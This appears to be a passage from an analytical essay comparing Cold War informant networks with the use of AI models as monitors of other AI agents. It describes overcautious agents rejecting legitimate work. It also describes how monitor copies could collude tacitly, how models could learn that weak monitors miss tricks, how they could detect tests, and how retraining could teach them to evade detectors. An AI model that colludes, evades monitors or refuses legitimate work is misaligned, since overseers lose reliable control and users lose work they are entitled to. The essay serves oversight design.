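Human informers could never be sure of each other, and much of their value came from that uncertainty. Copies of one model have no human equivalent, because even siblings or party comrades who share a background make up their own minds.

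In the table of payoffs, a supervisor who treats his colleague's choice as independent compares the entries in each column and finds that reporting always has the higher payoff. A copy that expects its twin to make the same choice, as Hammond and colleagues suggest it might, would compare only mutual silence, which yields 50, with mutual reporting, which yields 0. Raising the reward or the penalty would not change this comparison, because neither applies when both act alike. This way of turning watchers against each other could therefore fail completely with copies, even if they never communicate. It is uncertain how often models reason like this when they act as monitors.

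Mixing models is the natural answer, and recruiting informers from different circles is a human precedent for it. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to make the same collusive choice without discussing it. They cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models. But leading models from different companies share many errors, so a developer would have to measure how much its models' errors overlap, preferably on the kind of misconduct it is worried about.

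Copying weakens punishment as well. A scientist banned from secret work stayed banned, but a developer can change a model by 1% and release it under a new name with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues say that nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. This matters most where several companies' agents deal with each other, because a developer that monitors its own models knows which are copies.

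### Memory and reputation

Secret deals between a worker and a supervisor take time to develop. Tirole argues that the two learn to trust each other to keep quiet if they stay together, and that the worker can easily tell whether the supervisor kept his side of the bargain, because the worker knows what the supervisor could have seen. The owner would need a very long run of reports to judge the supervisor's loyalty. Organisations therefore have a reason to move supervisors around or hire outsiders. Tirole notes that mobile corps of senior civil servants in France serve partly this purpose.

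A developer can apply this advice far more thoroughly than any employer. An employer can end a relationship by moving someone to a new post, but that person will still remember it. A developer can give a monitor no memory of earlier cases and hide which agent produced the work. In Cahyono's pairs, the habit continued after the rewards stopped and ended only when both agents' memories were deleted.

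However, an agent can learn how closely it is watched without forming a relationship with its monitor. The economists Marinovic and Szydlowski argue that people who repeatedly get away with manipulation come to believe that their monitors are ineffective, and so manipulate more. They mention Volkswagen, where executives may have known as early as 2007 about the rigging of emissions tests, which came to light only in 2015. A model with no memory can't learn this at work, but it may already have learned it in training. If a weak monitor misses the same trick throughout training, the model will be rewarded for it each time.

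Forgetting also puts the authority at a disadvantage. A KGB handler could learn over the years which informers to believe, but a monitor that starts afresh with every case can't detect a pattern in one agent's small irregularities. The developer can keep that history in a separate log, but then something other than the monitor has to read it.

### Inspecting, testing and retraining

A handler could test an informer only a few times, at some risk of revealing the test, but a developer can plant thousands of violations and check whether a monitor reports them. If the monitor reports all of 300 planted violations, it very probably misses fewer than 1% of that kind, because a monitor that missed 1% would report all 300 only about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

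Economic theory supports the approach. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, and shows that it can work even when only the monitor sees the evidence and looking for it takes effort. Planting violations is a practical way to hold the monitor responsible, because the authority already knows what an honest report would contain. The KGB's secret test of "Rimkus" worked in a similar way.

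However, models can now often detect a test, and the 1% figure would then describe only how the monitor behaves in tests. Random checks on real work help because the monitor cannot safely assume that any case is unobserved. Someone still has to find out the truth in the cases chosen.

Developers can also look inside a model, which no handler could do with a person, but this is not yet enough. The detectors that confused colluding agents with refusing ones in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* had access to both the agents' messages and their internal activity while writing them. According to Idowu and colleagues, part of the difficulty is that a single component of a model may be involved in several unrelated ideas, so suppressing one that seems responsible for collusion may damage legitimate abilities.

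Retraining has no good human counterpart either. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to overlook five kinds of misconduct, then corrected them on one. Under three of the four correction methods, the monitors' approval rate for the other four kinds fell from 91% to 14–20%. Ordinary models missed 18–25%. However, a developer that retrains a model against a detector it also relies on may teach the model to avoid the detector. Idowu and colleagues expect an arms race of this kind.

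The human record is least useful here, and mostly too pessimistic. Many of the KGB's failures came from having too few officers to check its informers, and a developer with enough computing power can largely avoid that shortage.

### Whether models have any trust to lose

In East Germany, the loss of trust outlasted the Stasi. There is little reason to expect a similarly lasting loss among AI models, because they have no neighbours or careers, and a developer can delete an agent's memory or restore an earlier version.

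The work could still suffer in a similar way. Idowu and colleagues warn of "chilling effects", in which heavy penalties for collusion make agents so cautious that they avoid legitimate cooperation. An agent might reject good work to be safe, or keep a doubtful result out of a shared file because another agent could report it. The result could resemble a Soviet office where people kept their opinions to themselves, even if the agents felt no distrust. Luo and colleagues' training did not make agents reject everything, so a carefully chosen reward can probably prevent much of this excessive caution.

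If developers trained new models on the records of overcautious agents, the harm could pass from one generation of models to the next.

Limits on information are probably the more immediate drawback. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving each agent a different and incomplete view of a task, so that none can easily tell whether the others are keeping to a secret agreement. This closely resembles Groves's compartmentalization and could slow the work in the same way. With AI agents, at least, a developer can measure the effect by running the same task with and without the restriction.
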